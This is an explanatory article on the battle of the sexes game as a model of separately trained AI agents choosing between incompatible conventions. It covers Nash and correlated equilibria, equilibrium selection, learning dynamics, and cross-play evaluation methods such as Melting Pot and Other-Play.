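# The battle of the sexes as a model of AI systems choosing between incompatible conventions

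## The game, its three equilibria and the cost of mismatch

The battle of the sexes is a game in which two players both gain by making the same choice but disagree about which choice that should be. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced it in *Games and Decisions* (1957), and textbooks still use it to show how two parties with a strong common interest can fail to act together. It can also model AI systems that separate developers have built around different conventions. A convention here means one of several workable ways of acting together, which each party follows because it expects the other to.

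In Luce and Raiffa's story, a man and a woman must each choose between a prize fight and a ballet without consulting the other. The man prefers the fight and the woman the ballet, but both care more about spending the evening together than about what they see. *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the "Battle of the Sexes" game* (Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa, 2025) reproduces the original payoffs. If both go to the fight, the man gets 2 and the woman gets 1; if both go to the ballet, he gets 1 and she gets 2; and if they end up apart, each gets −1. Many later authors replace the couple with two friends choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, which keeps the abbreviation BoS.

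The game also applies beyond couples. *Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Osborne 2004), applies it to two merging firms that use different computer technologies. Both firms will do better with a common technology, but each would like it to be its own. Similarly, suppose two companies independently build software agents that must pass jobs to one another, using either of two formats, convention A or convention B. One company has designed and tested its agent (call it Row) around A, and the other has done the same for its agent (Column) around B. Either format would work, though each agent performs somewhat better with its own. If the agents use different formats, the job is lost.

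| | Column follows A | Column follows B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row follows A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row follows B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes* uses the same table, which is Luce and Raiffa's with 1 added to every number. The addition doesn't change any comparison either player could make.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

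A game of this kind consists of the players, the actions available to each, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. A player's strategy is either a single action or, as below, a set of probabilities for choosing among actions. Payoffs are numbers that represent the preferences. Only their order matters when players choose definite actions, but their sizes also matter when chance is involved, because a player then has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

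Osborne's table gives the players 2 and 1 for a match and 0 each for a mismatch, so it looks like Luce and Raiffa's with a milder penalty. The two tables describe the same game if players choose definite actions, but not if they randomise, when the equilibrium probabilities differ.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Strategic games*, equivalently require that every player's action be the best one for it, given what the others are doing. In the running example, if both agents follow A, neither will switch, because Row would fall from 3 to 0 and Column from 2 to 0. The same holds, with the numbers exchanged, if both follow B. If Row follows A while Column follows B, either could go from 0 to 2 by joining the other. If Row follows B while Column follows A, either could go from 0 to 3 by switching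 to its own favourite. The two matches are therefore the game's only equilibria in definite actions. Osborne describes such outcomes as stable social norms, which is very nearly what "convention" means here, since no agent has a reason to leave A when everyone else follows it.

Both matches are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. Moving from A to B helps Column but hurts Row. Neither mismatch is Pareto-optimal, because both players would do better in either match.

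### Neither pure coordination nor a prisoner's dilemma

The battle of the sexes differs from pure coordination games, which people often class it with, and from the prisoner's dilemma, which they sometimes confuse it with. The differences are easiest to see with the payoffs side by side.

| Row's choice, Column's choice | Battle of the sexes | Pure coordination | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
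| First, first | 3, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |
| First, second | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Second, first | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Second, second | 2, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

In a pure coordination game, the players only need to match and do not care on which option. Drivers choosing a side of the road are the usual example. Anyone's suggestion settles the matter, because neither driver has a reason to resist it. In the battle of the sexes, suggesting A also means suggesting that Column take the smaller share.

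The term "pure coordination" is not used consistently. *Asymmetric games on networks* (2020), a study of networked players with differing tastes, uses it for a game in which both players favour the same option, which makes that option the obvious answer. Drivers have no obvious answer but no conflict of interest either, while Row and Column have a conflict of interest and no obvious answer.

The prisoner's dilemma differs in another way. Two suspects can each stay quiet (the first choice in the table) or inform on the other (the second). Informing gives a higher payoff whatever the other suspect does, so both inform and get 1 each, although silence would have given them 2 each. Even if they agreed to stay quiet, each could gain by betraying the other. In the battle of the sexes, once Row and Column have matched, either would lose by breaking the match, so an agreement between them would need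 no enforcement. A player can gain if the other believes it will not give way, but neither gains from an actual mismatch. As MathWorld notes, the conflict is over which equilibrium to select, not whether to cooperate.

Game theorists call situations like this mixed-motive because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In games of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that such games are rare. According to the Nobel Prize (2005) background paper on his work, he emphasised that almost all multi-person decisions mix common and conflicting interests. In the running example, the common interest is larger, because Row loses 1 by getting the match it likes less and a further 2 if there is no match.

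### The equilibrium in which both agents randomise

In the third equilibrium, both agents randomise between A and B. Let q be the probability that Column follows A. Row's expected payoff is 3q from following A and 2(1 − q) from following B. These are equal when 3q = 2 − 2q, so q = 2/5. If q is higher, Row should always follow A, and if it is lower, Row should always follow B. Row is willing to randomise only when q is exactly 2/5, because only then are the two expected payoffs equal.

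The same reasoning applies to Column. Let p be the probability that Row follows A. Column expects 2p from A and 3(1 − p) from B, and these are equal when p = 3/5. In the mixed equilibrium, therefore, Row follows A with probability 3/5 and Column follows B with probability 3/5, and neither can do better by changing its odds. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, works through the version with payoffs of 2 and 1, drawing each player's best reply as a curve. The curves cross at exactly three points, the two matches and one mixture. With the payoffs of 3 and 2 used here, there are still three crossings, but the middle one moves slightly.

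The agents choose independently, so the chance of each outcome is a simple product. They match on A with probability 3/5 × 2/5, or 24 percent, and on B with the same probability. They both follow their own favourite 36 percent of the time, and both follow the other's favourite 16 percent of the time. In total they match 48 percent of the time and mismatch 52 percent. Row's expected payoff is 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.2, and Column's is also 1.2. (On Luce and Raiffa's original scale this is 1/5, the figure Luzzati and colleagues report.)

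An agent that followed the other's convention would earn 2, provided the other held to it. The mixed equilibrium gives both agents the same expected payoff, but it is less than the disadvantaged agent earns when both follow the same convention.

In the mixed equilibrium, Row's probability of 3/5 depends on Column's payoffs, not Row's, because this probability leaves Column indifferent between the two conventions. Row has no reason to keep to it, since at equilibrium every choice gives Row an expected payoff of 1.2. If Column chooses A even slightly more often than at equilibrium, Row's best reply is to choose A every time.

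Osborne offers an interpretation of the mixed equilibrium in which no agent has to randomise. Row's place is filled from a large population of agents, of which 60 percent always follow A and the rest always follow B. Column's place is filled from another population with the proportions reversed. A pair drawn at random, one from each population, matches 48 percent of the time, and no agent would gain by changing its habit. This interpretation suits software with fixed habits better than one in which each agent tosses a weighted coin. It explains why such proportions would persist if they arose, but it gives no reason to expect two companies' products to reach them.

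### How conflict affects the chance of a match

The calculation generalises easily. Let a be what a player gets from a match on its favourite convention and b what it gets from a match on the other, with a greater than b, b greater than 0, and a mismatch paying 0. Row is indifferent when aq = b(1 − q), so q = b/(a + b). It follows that in the mixed equilibrium:

- each player follows its favourite with probability a/(a + b);
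- each player's expected payoff is ab/(a + b);
- the players match with probability 2ab/(a + b)².

The mixed equilibrium gives each player b multiplied by a/(a + b). Because that fraction is less than 1, the result is always less than b, the payoff to the player who gives way when the two match. *Asymmetric games on networks* reaches the same conclusion with payoffs of 1 and s, where the mixed equilibrium gives s/(1 + s) and a player's less preferred match gives s.

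The effect of conflict on the chance of a match is easier to see if the last formula is written as ½ × [1 − ((a − b)/(a + b))²]. When a and b are equal, the second term is zero and the players match half the time. As the gap between a and b grows relative to their sum, the probability falls towards zero. The table holds the sum at 5, so the rows differ only in how unevenly a match divides the gains.

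| Favoured payoff a | Other payoff b | Probability of following own favourite | Probability of a match | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 48% | 1.20 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 70% | 42% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 32% | 0.80 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 90% | 18% | 0.45 |

The middle row is familiar from teaching. In Brown University's course notes *Battle of the Sexes*, two forgetful friends get 7 and 3 from a shared evening, the same ratio as in that row. In the American Mathematical Society's *Elliptic curves come to date night* (2024), a couple chooses a board game and a dessert, each following their own taste 70 percent of the time. Both insist on 49 percent of evenings and both give way on 9 percent, so their choices fit on the remaining 42 percent.

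Two points in the table seem to me easy to miss, and both bear on AI conventions.

When two agents disagree only mildly about which convention is better, most of their mismatches come from choosing independently rather than from the disagreement. Agents with equal payoffs from either convention, each picking at random, would still mismatch half the time, and changing the payoffs to 3 and 2 raises that rate by only 2 percentage points. The disagreement does make the problem harder to fix, because the agents no longer welcome the same remedy.

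Sharper conflict also reduces what an agent gains by giving way. With payoffs of 3 and 2, an agent gains 0.8 by moving from the mixed equilibrium to its less favoured match. With payoffs of 4.5 and 0.5, it gains only 0.05, so it has hardly any reason to concede, even though the pair as a whole is losing far more.

### Insisting, giving way and randomising

"Coordination failure" can refer to three different situations in this game. Each agent may insist on its own favourite convention. Each may defer to the other's favourite out of caution or politeness, so that they still fail to match and both follow the convention they like less. Or both may randomise, and so match only some of the time.

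In equilibrium, the agents can mismatch only if they randomise at the odds derived above. If both insist on their favourite convention, either could raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by conceding alone, and if both give way, either could raise its payoff from 0 to 3 by returning to its favourite alone. If both switch at once, they still mismatch. So when two agents with settled habits fail to coordinate, they are usually playing outside equilibrium, and at least one of them has a wrong expectation about what the other will do.

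Such expectations can be reasonable. Suppose Row knows nothing about Column and thinks it equally likely to follow A or B. Row expects 1.5 from following A and 1 from following B, so it follows A. Column reasons the same way and follows B. Each makes the best choice given its beliefs, but they are certain to mismatch, which is worse for both than the mixed equilibrium and much worse than either match.

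Nash equilibrium rules this out by assuming that each player's belief about the other is correct. Osborne bases that assumption on the players' experience with many past partners, which has taught them how partners of that type behave. Agents from separate developers may have no such experience when they first meet. For them, the three equilibria describe where play could settle but are a poor guide to what happens first.

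### What the model assumes

The analysis so far simplifies by assuming that each party knows what every outcome is worth to both, and that every mismatch is equally bad. Luzzati and colleagues object that the second assumption fits Luce and Raiffa's story poorly, since a man who prefers boxing should presumably enjoy it a little even alone. If he does, both matches are still equilibria so long as company matters more to him. But a large enough standalone value, meaning what a party earns from its favourite convention without the other party, would change the game.

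Each player moves once, and the moves are simultaneous. As Osborne explains, this requires only that neither player knows the other's choice when making its own, so two companies that fix their designs months apart still qualify if neither has seen the other's. Because there is only one round, the players cannot take turns getting the outcome each prefers. Luzzati and colleagues think a single round is a poor model of couples, but a rather better one of drafting a constitution or forming a government.

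The players cannot talk beforehand. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin remarked in 1996 that this "assumes the couple is rather odd", since normal couples discuss where to go. The labels A and B also carry no meaning, so the agents cannot use a convention's name, age or fame to settle on the same one.

The game has exactly two options, and neither player can add a third. Luzzati and colleagues show how much a third option can matter. In one of their examples, an evening together at one partner's favourite event is worth 9 to that partner and 5 to the other, while a film together is worth 7 to each. All three shared evenings are equilibria, but the film favours neither partner, and Luzzati and colleagues consider it a strong candidate for the choice both would expect. Two file formats may allow no such compromise, though a translator between them might serve a similar purpose.

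Finally, the players in the game compare expected payoffs and choose the best reply to what they believe the other will do. A trained agent may not do this when it meets a new partner. It may follow A because A worked with its training partners, and keep following A even while the payoff stays at 0.

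## Why the game itself does not select a convention

Row and Column can both work out that a match on A and a match on B are equilibria, but this gives neither a reason to aim for one over the other. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made the most ambitious attempt to solve it in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection* (1988). They set out to pick a single equilibrium for every game, so their theory is a good test of the claim that nothing in the battle of the sexes favours one convention over the other.

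### Harsanyi and Selten's criteria

*Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) bases the theory on three requirements. It should recommend exactly one strategy to each player, no player should gain by departing from the recommendation, and the recommendation should depend only on the mathematical structure of the game. Two software agents would therefore get the same advice as a couple planning an evening if their payoff tables were the same.

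Harsanyi and Selten compare equilibria first by payoff dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more from it. In the stag hunt, as van Damme presents it, two hunters get 4 each if both pursue a stag and 2 each if both take a safer course. Harsanyi and Selten choose the stag by this criterion, even though a hunter who pursues it alone gets nothing. In the battle of the sexes, payoff dominance doesn't select either equilibrium, because Row gets more from A and Column gets more from B.

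Their other criterion is risk dominance, which compares how much the players stand to lose by leaving each equilibrium. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

| | Row's loss from deviating | Column's loss from deviating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match on A | 3 | 2 | 6 |
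| Match on B | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The result is a tie. Changing the units of either agent's payoffs would preserve it, since doubling all of Row's numbers would double both products. But the tie depends on the symmetry of the game. If only Row's payoff from a match on A changed, from 3 to 4, the products would be 8 and 6, and A would risk-dominate B.

The tie is partly an assumption. Harsanyi and Selten also derive risk dominance from four axioms, one of which stipulates a tie whenever the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria. Anyone who thinks rational players should be able to break the tie will reject that axiom, and the arithmetic gives them no further reason to accept it.

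Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance for larger games through the players' initial beliefs, and that definition can also be applied here. Suppose Row believes that A is the solution with probability z. Column doesn't know z and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Row does best to follow A whenever z is above 2/5, so Column expects Row to follow A with probability 3/5. By the same steps, Row expects Column to follow A with probability 2/5. These are the same probabilities as in the mixed equilibrium.

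Swapping the two agents and also swapping the names A and B leaves the payoff table unchanged. Advice based only on the table must therefore be the same for both agents when phrased in terms of "your own favourite" and "the other's favourite". The only such advice that is also an equilibrium is to randomise, which leads the agents to match 48 percent of the time.

Few researchers still defend this approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). One reason is that Harsanyi and Selten's theory also prescribes randomising in pure coordination games, such as two friends choosing between restaurants they like equally, although people often manage to meet in such games. Others object to the theory's requirement that context should never matter. Suppose Row could have declined the job for a certain payoff of 2.5, and Column sees that Row has taken it on. Row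 would have had little reason to do so unless it expected 3, so Column has a reason to follow A. If Column had held the option to decline, Row would have a reason to follow B. Van Damme shows this with slightly different payoffs and concludes that a theory which allows such inferences has to leave both matches open. Neither this approach nor Harsanyi and Selten's selects a match from the payoff table alone, and van Damme regards the two as coherent but incompatible.

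### "I choose A if you do"

Two agents cannot reason their way to the same convention just by being rational and knowing that the other is too, however rational they are, because every step of the reasoning is conditional. Row should follow A if Column will, and Column will follow A if it expects Row to. Row can expect Column to follow A only if it thinks Column expects Row to follow A, and so on.

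The philosopher David Lewis analyses this regress in *Convention* (1969). He calls an expectation about what someone will do a first-order expectation, an expectation about someone else's first-order expectation a second-order one, and so on. An expectation of any order is enough to start the reasoning. If Row believes that Column expects Row to follow A, Row can infer that Column will follow A, and should then follow A too. The payoffs and the agents' rationality allow them to infer one expectation from another, but don't supply a starting expectation about A, and one about B would have worked just as well.

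A more formal method gives the same result. It repeatedly removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief about what the other player will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves each player with one action. In the battle of the sexes, it removes nothing, because A is Row's best reply if Column is likely enough to follow A, and B is its best reply otherwise. All four cells of the table survive, including both mismatches. Row can follow A while Column follows B, each with a consistent reason to expect the other to follow the same convention as itself.

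### Focal points and precedent

Something other than the payoffs has to start the chain, and it can't be an explicit agreement because the agents in this game cannot talk. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling proposed the focal point, an option that stands out to all players and so attracts their choices without communication. In his best-known experiment, he asked people to pick a time and place to meet a friend in New York City on a given day, with no chance to confer. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Lewis remarks that the option that stands out could even be uniquely bad, provided the players notice its uniqueness and expect each other to notice it.

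Margaret Gilbert objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that noticing a conspicuous option gives people no reason to choose it unless they already expect the other party to choose it because it is conspicuous. Lewis would reply that people tend to pick the conspicuous option when they have nothing better to go on, or at least suspect each other of doing so, and that this is enough to start the chain of expectations. That tendency is a fact about human psychology rather than about games, so whether separately built agents share it is an empirical question.

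A conflict of interest also makes focal points less reliable. Lewis measures the difficulty of reaching an equilibrium by how confident each party must be in the other before it will play its part. In a pure coordination game with equal payoffs, any confidence above 50 percent is enough, so a slight hint will do. In the running example, Row will follow A if it is more than 40 percent sure that Column will, but Column needs to be more than 60 percent sure of Row. Suppose some feature of A makes each agent 55 percent confident that the other will follow it. Row follows A, but Column expects 1.10 from A and 1.35 from B, so it follows B and they mismatch. The same hint would have been enough in the pure coordination game, but here it is too weak to make Column give up the convention it prefers.

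Precedent is a kind of focal point in which an option stands out because it worked last time. The agents need not have met before, or even know of the same cases. On Lewis's account, each need only know of some cases that were settled the same way and expect the other to know of some too. Lewis calls such a regularity a convention if everyone conforms, expects others to conform and prefers to conform if they do, and if everyone would likewise have preferred to conform to some alternative had others followed that instead. The last condition makes conventions arbitrary, because another regularity could always have worked instead.

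Lewis does not require the parties' interests to coincide perfectly, but he wants them to coincide more than they conflict. With payoffs of 3 and 2, the agents' payoffs differ by 1 when they match, while each agent's payoff varies by up to 3 across outcomes, so the example probably qualifies. With payoffs of 4.5 and 0.5, the difference when they match is 4, and it is doubtful that Lewis meant his theory to cover such a case.

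Precedents can be ambiguous too. Lewis's example is a telephone call that gets cut off. Yesterday I rang you, and I called back. Today you rang me, and it is unclear whether the precedent is that I call back or that the original caller does. Similarly, suppose that yesterday Row sent Column a job and both used A, Row's preferred convention. When Column sends the next job, the precedent could be to use A again or to use the convention the sender prefers, which is now Column's. The two agents also benefit from different readings, which was not much of a problem in Lewis's case. A longer record helps, because if the agents used A whoever was sending, that rules out the second reading. But any record fits many patterns. The economist Robert Sugden argues that learning from past play requires shared standards for deciding which pattern to continue, and that acquiring those standards is a new coordination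 problem.

### Roles that do not affect the payoffs

The sender's-convention rule depends on which agent is the sender. Both agents can see this difference, but it doesn't change any payoff. The biologist John Maynard Smith called this kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. His standard case is a contest between two animals over a territory. If the owner always fights and the intruder always retreats, they avoid a harmful struggle, even though ownership makes neither of them stronger.

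If both agents use the sender's convention, they always match. Neither gains by departing from the rule, because its payoff would fall from 2 or 3 to 0. If each is the sender half the time, both average 2.5. Unlike the payoffs, the role lets the same instruction produce different behaviour in the two agents.

The game still doesn't determine whether agents should use the sender's convention or the receiver's, since both rules are equally stable and give the same average payoff. In Maynard Smith's setting, intruders could in principle always win and owners always retreat, though biologists consider that less plausible. If agents play fixed roles, with Row always sending, they still have to choose between A and B, because the sender's rule then means A and the receiver's rule means B.

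### Aumann's coin toss

A shared random signal can do the same work as a role. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the idea now known as correlated equilibrium, an arrangement in which players follow a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it. (The name came from Robert Rosenthal in the same year, according to Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a review of the paper's first fifty years.)

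Suppose Row and Column both see the toss of a fair coin, and each follows A on heads and B on tails. They always match. Row's expected payoff is ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5, and Column's is ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. This is more than twice the 1.2 each expects in the mixed equilibrium.

Both agents must also have reason to follow the coin after it lands, when one of them knows it has lost. On heads, Column would prefer that both follow B. But it expects Row to follow A, so it gets 2 by following A and 0 by following B. On tails, Row is in the same position, so nobody has to enforce the result. Forges and Ray report that in laboratory experiments where a mediator recommends actions to people, a large majority follow the recommendations, although it is hard to establish why.

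A biased coin also works. If it lands heads with probability h, Row expects 2 + h and Column expects 3 − h, and neither gains by disobeying, whatever h is. Correlated equilibrium on its own therefore leaves even more candidates than Nash equilibrium. Requiring a solution to treat the players alike singles out the fair coin. Harsanyi and Selten imposed the same requirement but arrived at the mixed equilibrium, because they assumed that the players choose independently. If the players can share a signal, a solution can treat them alike without lowering their expected payoffs.

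In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) remarked that the usual justification for Nash equilibrium, in which each player does its part because it expects the other to, will strike many people as "a plain old circular argument". He then proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, and their beliefs differ only because their information does, they must play some correlated equilibrium.

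In the running example, Aumann's assumptions guarantee that the agents match at least 48 percent of the time. Let M be the overall probability of a match, x the probability that both agents insist on their favourites, and y the probability that both give way. An agent following its own favourite must not gain by switching, and applying this to both agents gives x ≤ ¾M. The same condition for agents following the other's favourite gives y ≤ ⅓M. Since M + x + y = 1, M must be at least 12/25, which is the match rate in the mixed equilibrium. The assumptions allow any rate from 48 percent upwards, and they don't favour either convention.

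Even that guarantee depends on the assumption about beliefs that Aumann calls the common prior assumption. Without it, rational agents can still choose different conventions every time if each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either one. Agents with separate histories may well start with such beliefs.

### What the coin requires

A coin toss works only if both agents observe it and already share an understanding of what each result means. If Row takes heads to mean A while Column takes heads to mean B, they mismatch on every toss. They must also settle on which signal to use, since the parity of the job number would work as well as a coin.

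Choosing how to read the coin is also a choice between conventions, but an easier one. Before the toss, "heads means A" and "heads means B" are each worth 2.5 to both agents if they agree on the reading, and 0 if they disagree. This is a pure coordination game, in which the agents still need to match but have no conflict of interest, so either could propose a reading and the other would have no reason to object. The proposal has to come before the toss, because once the coin has landed on heads, Row prefers one reading and Column the other, and they are playing the battle of the sexes again.

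Without any signal or visible difference in roles, two agents that follow the same rule can coordinate only to a limited extent. Since the labels A and B carry no meaning, the rule can only be to choose one's own favourite with some probability r. The agents then match with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at most one half, and each has an expected payoff of 5r(1 − r), which is at most 1.25. Both maximums occur at r = ½, but this rule is unstable because an agent that knew its partner was choosing at even odds could get an expected payoff of 1.5 by always choosing its own favourite.

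The symmetric game has a fair solution worth 2.5 to each agent, but two agents with no common signal cannot reach it reliably. They could match every time if one always gave way, but the payoffs don't determine which one should.

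## How separate training runs settle on different conventions

Many AI agents learn by trial and error, repeating whatever has succeeded instead of working out what a rational player would do. Over many rounds with the same partner, they usually settle on a shared convention, even though the payoffs favour neither one. Which convention they settle on depends on how training began and on chance. Two companies can therefore each train a pair of agents that coordinate well with each other, but an agent from one pair may fail to coordinate with an agent from the other.

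### Learning in the running example

Let x be the probability that Row follows A and y the probability that Column does. From the expected payoffs worked out earlier, A is better than B by 5y − 2 for Row and by 5x − 3 for Column. (A negative number means that B is better.) A simple learner shifts towards the better action, and shifts faster when the advantage is larger. The replicator equations, which come from evolutionary biology, describe this:

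- x′ = x(1 − x)(5y − 2)
- y′ = y(1 − y)(5x − 3)

Here x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) slow learning when an agent almost always takes the same action, since it then gets little experience of the other.

The probabilities stop changing at five points.

| x, y | What the agents do | Payoffs | Pairs that start nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Match on A | 3, 2 | Move towards it |
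| 0, 0 | Match on B | 2, 3 | Move towards it |
| 1, 0 | Each insists on its favourite | 0, 0 | Move away |
| 0, 1 | Each gives way | 0, 0 | Move away |
| 3/5, 2/5 | Both randomise | 1.2, 1.2 | Almost all move away |

Near the match on A, 5y − 2 is close to 3 and 5x − 3 is close to 2, so both probabilities rise towards 1. Near the match on B, the same expressions are close to −2 and −3, so both probabilities fall towards 0.

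The mixed equilibrium is a saddle, a point that attracts from some directions and repels in others. If x + y = 1, the equations give x′ = x(1 − x)(3 − 5x) and y′ = −x′, so the sum stays at 1 while x moves to 3/5 and y to 2/5. If the sum starts even slightly above 1, the pair ends up matching on A, and if it starts slightly below 1, on B.

The condition x + y > 1 is the same as x > 1 − y, which means that Row is more likely to follow its favourite than Column is to follow its own. So the pair settles on the favourite of the agent that follows its own favourite more often at the start of training. Suppose Row starts by following A 70 percent of the time and Column starts by following B 60 percent of the time. Then y is 0.4 and 5y − 2 is 0, so Row has no reason to change at first. Column does better with A and shifts towards it, which makes A better for Row too, and the pair settles on A.

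Two agents that start by choosing at random, at x = y = 1/2, are exactly on the dividing line. Each drifts towards its own favourite, and their expected payoffs fall from 1.25 to 1.2 as they approach the saddle. In practice, training uses random samples of play, which move the agents off the line. A few chance matches on A make both agents more likely to choose A, and under the equations that difference then grows. Chance matches on B are equally likely, so about half of such runs should settle on each convention.

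Real training algorithms are more complicated than these equations and learn at different speeds. But if an algorithm treats the two agents alike and they start with even odds of choosing A or B, only noise can determine which convention they settle on.

### Learning with a partner that never changes

If Column always follows B, y stays at 0 and x′ = −2x(1 − x). Row then moves to B as long as it sometimes plays B at the start. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) reports simulations of this kind with the same payoffs as the running example.

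Their AI agents use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Their "humans" are also programs, based on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses weigh more than equal gains. Some of these simulated humans learn, while others have the payoff table from the start and never change. The unchanging kind chooses as if the other player will make the best reply to whatever it does. In Row's place, it therefore values A at 3 and B at 2, and always follows A.

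Each pairing ran for 50,000 rounds. When the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, the unchanging agent got its favourite match against every learner. When two unchanging agents met, both earned 0 because each kept choosing its own favourite instead of adapting to the other.

The learning "humans" also did poorly against other learners. Under two of the three ways of setting the reference point from which they measured gains and losses, they chose the partner's favourite about 90 percent of the time and their own about 10 percent. With a partner that always chooses its own favourite, this earns them 1.8 instead of 2 and cuts the partner's payoff from 3 to 2.7. Waldner and colleagues attribute this mixing to prospect theory, which makes the difference between two outcomes seem smaller when both are far above the reference point. This is a prediction of their model, which they did not test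 on actual people.

A fixed agent can have this advantage without a strategy of holding out, because its developer may have stopped training it before release. But if both developers have stopped training their agents, the agents can be stuck like the two unchanging agents in the simulation.

### Self-play and cross-play

Developers commonly evaluate an agent by self-play, pairing it with the partner it trained with. Cross-play pairs it with an agent from a separate training run. Suppose half of all runs settle on A and half on B. In self-play, every pair matches, and the average payoff per agent is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. In cross-play, Row from one run and Column from another match only half the time, so the average is 1.25, a drop that developers can't detect from the self-play score.

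More generally, if a share f of runs settles on A, agents from different runs match with probability f² + (1 − f)².

| Runs that settle on A | Average in self-play | Matches in cross-play | Average in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 58% | 1.45 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 82% | 2.05 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 100% | 2.5 |

Cross-play among one company's own runs can also mislead. Suppose the company behind Row starts Row with a strong bias toward A, and 90 percent of its runs settle on A. The company behind Column does the reverse, and 90 percent of its runs settle on B. Each company's runs average 2.5 in self-play and 2.05 in cross-play with one another. But when the first company's Row meets the second company's Column, they match only 18 percent of the time and average 0.45.

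Training method can matter as well as chance. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that agents from two established training methods depended on how their training partners were produced, while agents trained with partners of deliberately limited cognitive ability did not.

Google DeepMind's test suite Melting Pot applies the same idea to groups. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The suite lets agents train freely in an environment, then tests them there with unfamiliar partners, without further training. Leibo and colleagues found that these tests revealed weaknesses that training scores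 had not.

One of these environments is a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which agents move around a map and collect tokens for either composer. When two agents interact, each chooses a composer with probability equal to that composer's share of the tokens the agent carries. Both start with one token of each kind, so with the running example's payoffs they would expect 1.25 each if they interacted immediately. An agent can commit to a composer by collecting more of that kind, or watch what its partner collects and collect the same. Some test scenarios place an agent among partners that always choose Bach, or among partners that always choose Stravinsky.

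In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) added separate roles for Bach fans and Stravinsky fans. For the repeated two-player version, they trained a group of agents together, with two in each role. Such a group can develop its own convention, so testing its members with outsiders shows whether they can follow a different one.

The same suite includes a related game with sixteen players and three colours of berry. Half the players earn 2 from a red berry and 1 from any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. The more berries there are of one colour, the faster they ripen, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mixture. If players shared the ripe berries equally, a player that prefers red would get roughly 6 units from an all-red field, 3 from an all-green one and 1.3 from the mixture. In one test, four players that prefer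 red join twelve that plant green. Agapiou and colleagues write that the four have to accept the majority's convention.

### Other-Play

One response to the cross-play problem is to train agents to avoid arbitrary choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed an early method for this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Zero-shot coordination means coordination between separately developed agents at their first meeting, without retraining.

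Other-Play uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its payoffs and rules unchanged. Ordinary self-play trains a pair of policies to maximise their expected score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is one of these relabellings, drawn at random. In practice, the algorithm shows each agent a differently relabelled version of the game in every training episode. A convention that depends on a particular label then fails during training, as it would with a separately trained partner.

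Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 in training, but separate runs settle on different levers, so agents from different runs earn nothing when paired. Strangers who picked among the nine at random would average about 0.11. Other-Play selects the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that agents can distinguish from the rest without labels.

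Hu and colleagues then ran tests on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see only each other's cards and give hints about them. The maximum score is 25. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so they used colour swaps as the symmetries. They trained twelve agents with each method, using different random seeds and network designs. The base method, SAD, was the best learning method for the game at the time. Some versions also trained the agents to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

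| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play, but in cross-play the base method's agents misread each other's hints. For example, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removed much of the problem, though the prediction task alone helped slightly more. Some private codes survived Other-Play because a rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" stays the same when the colours are swapped.

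Twenty members of a board game club also played with two of the agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

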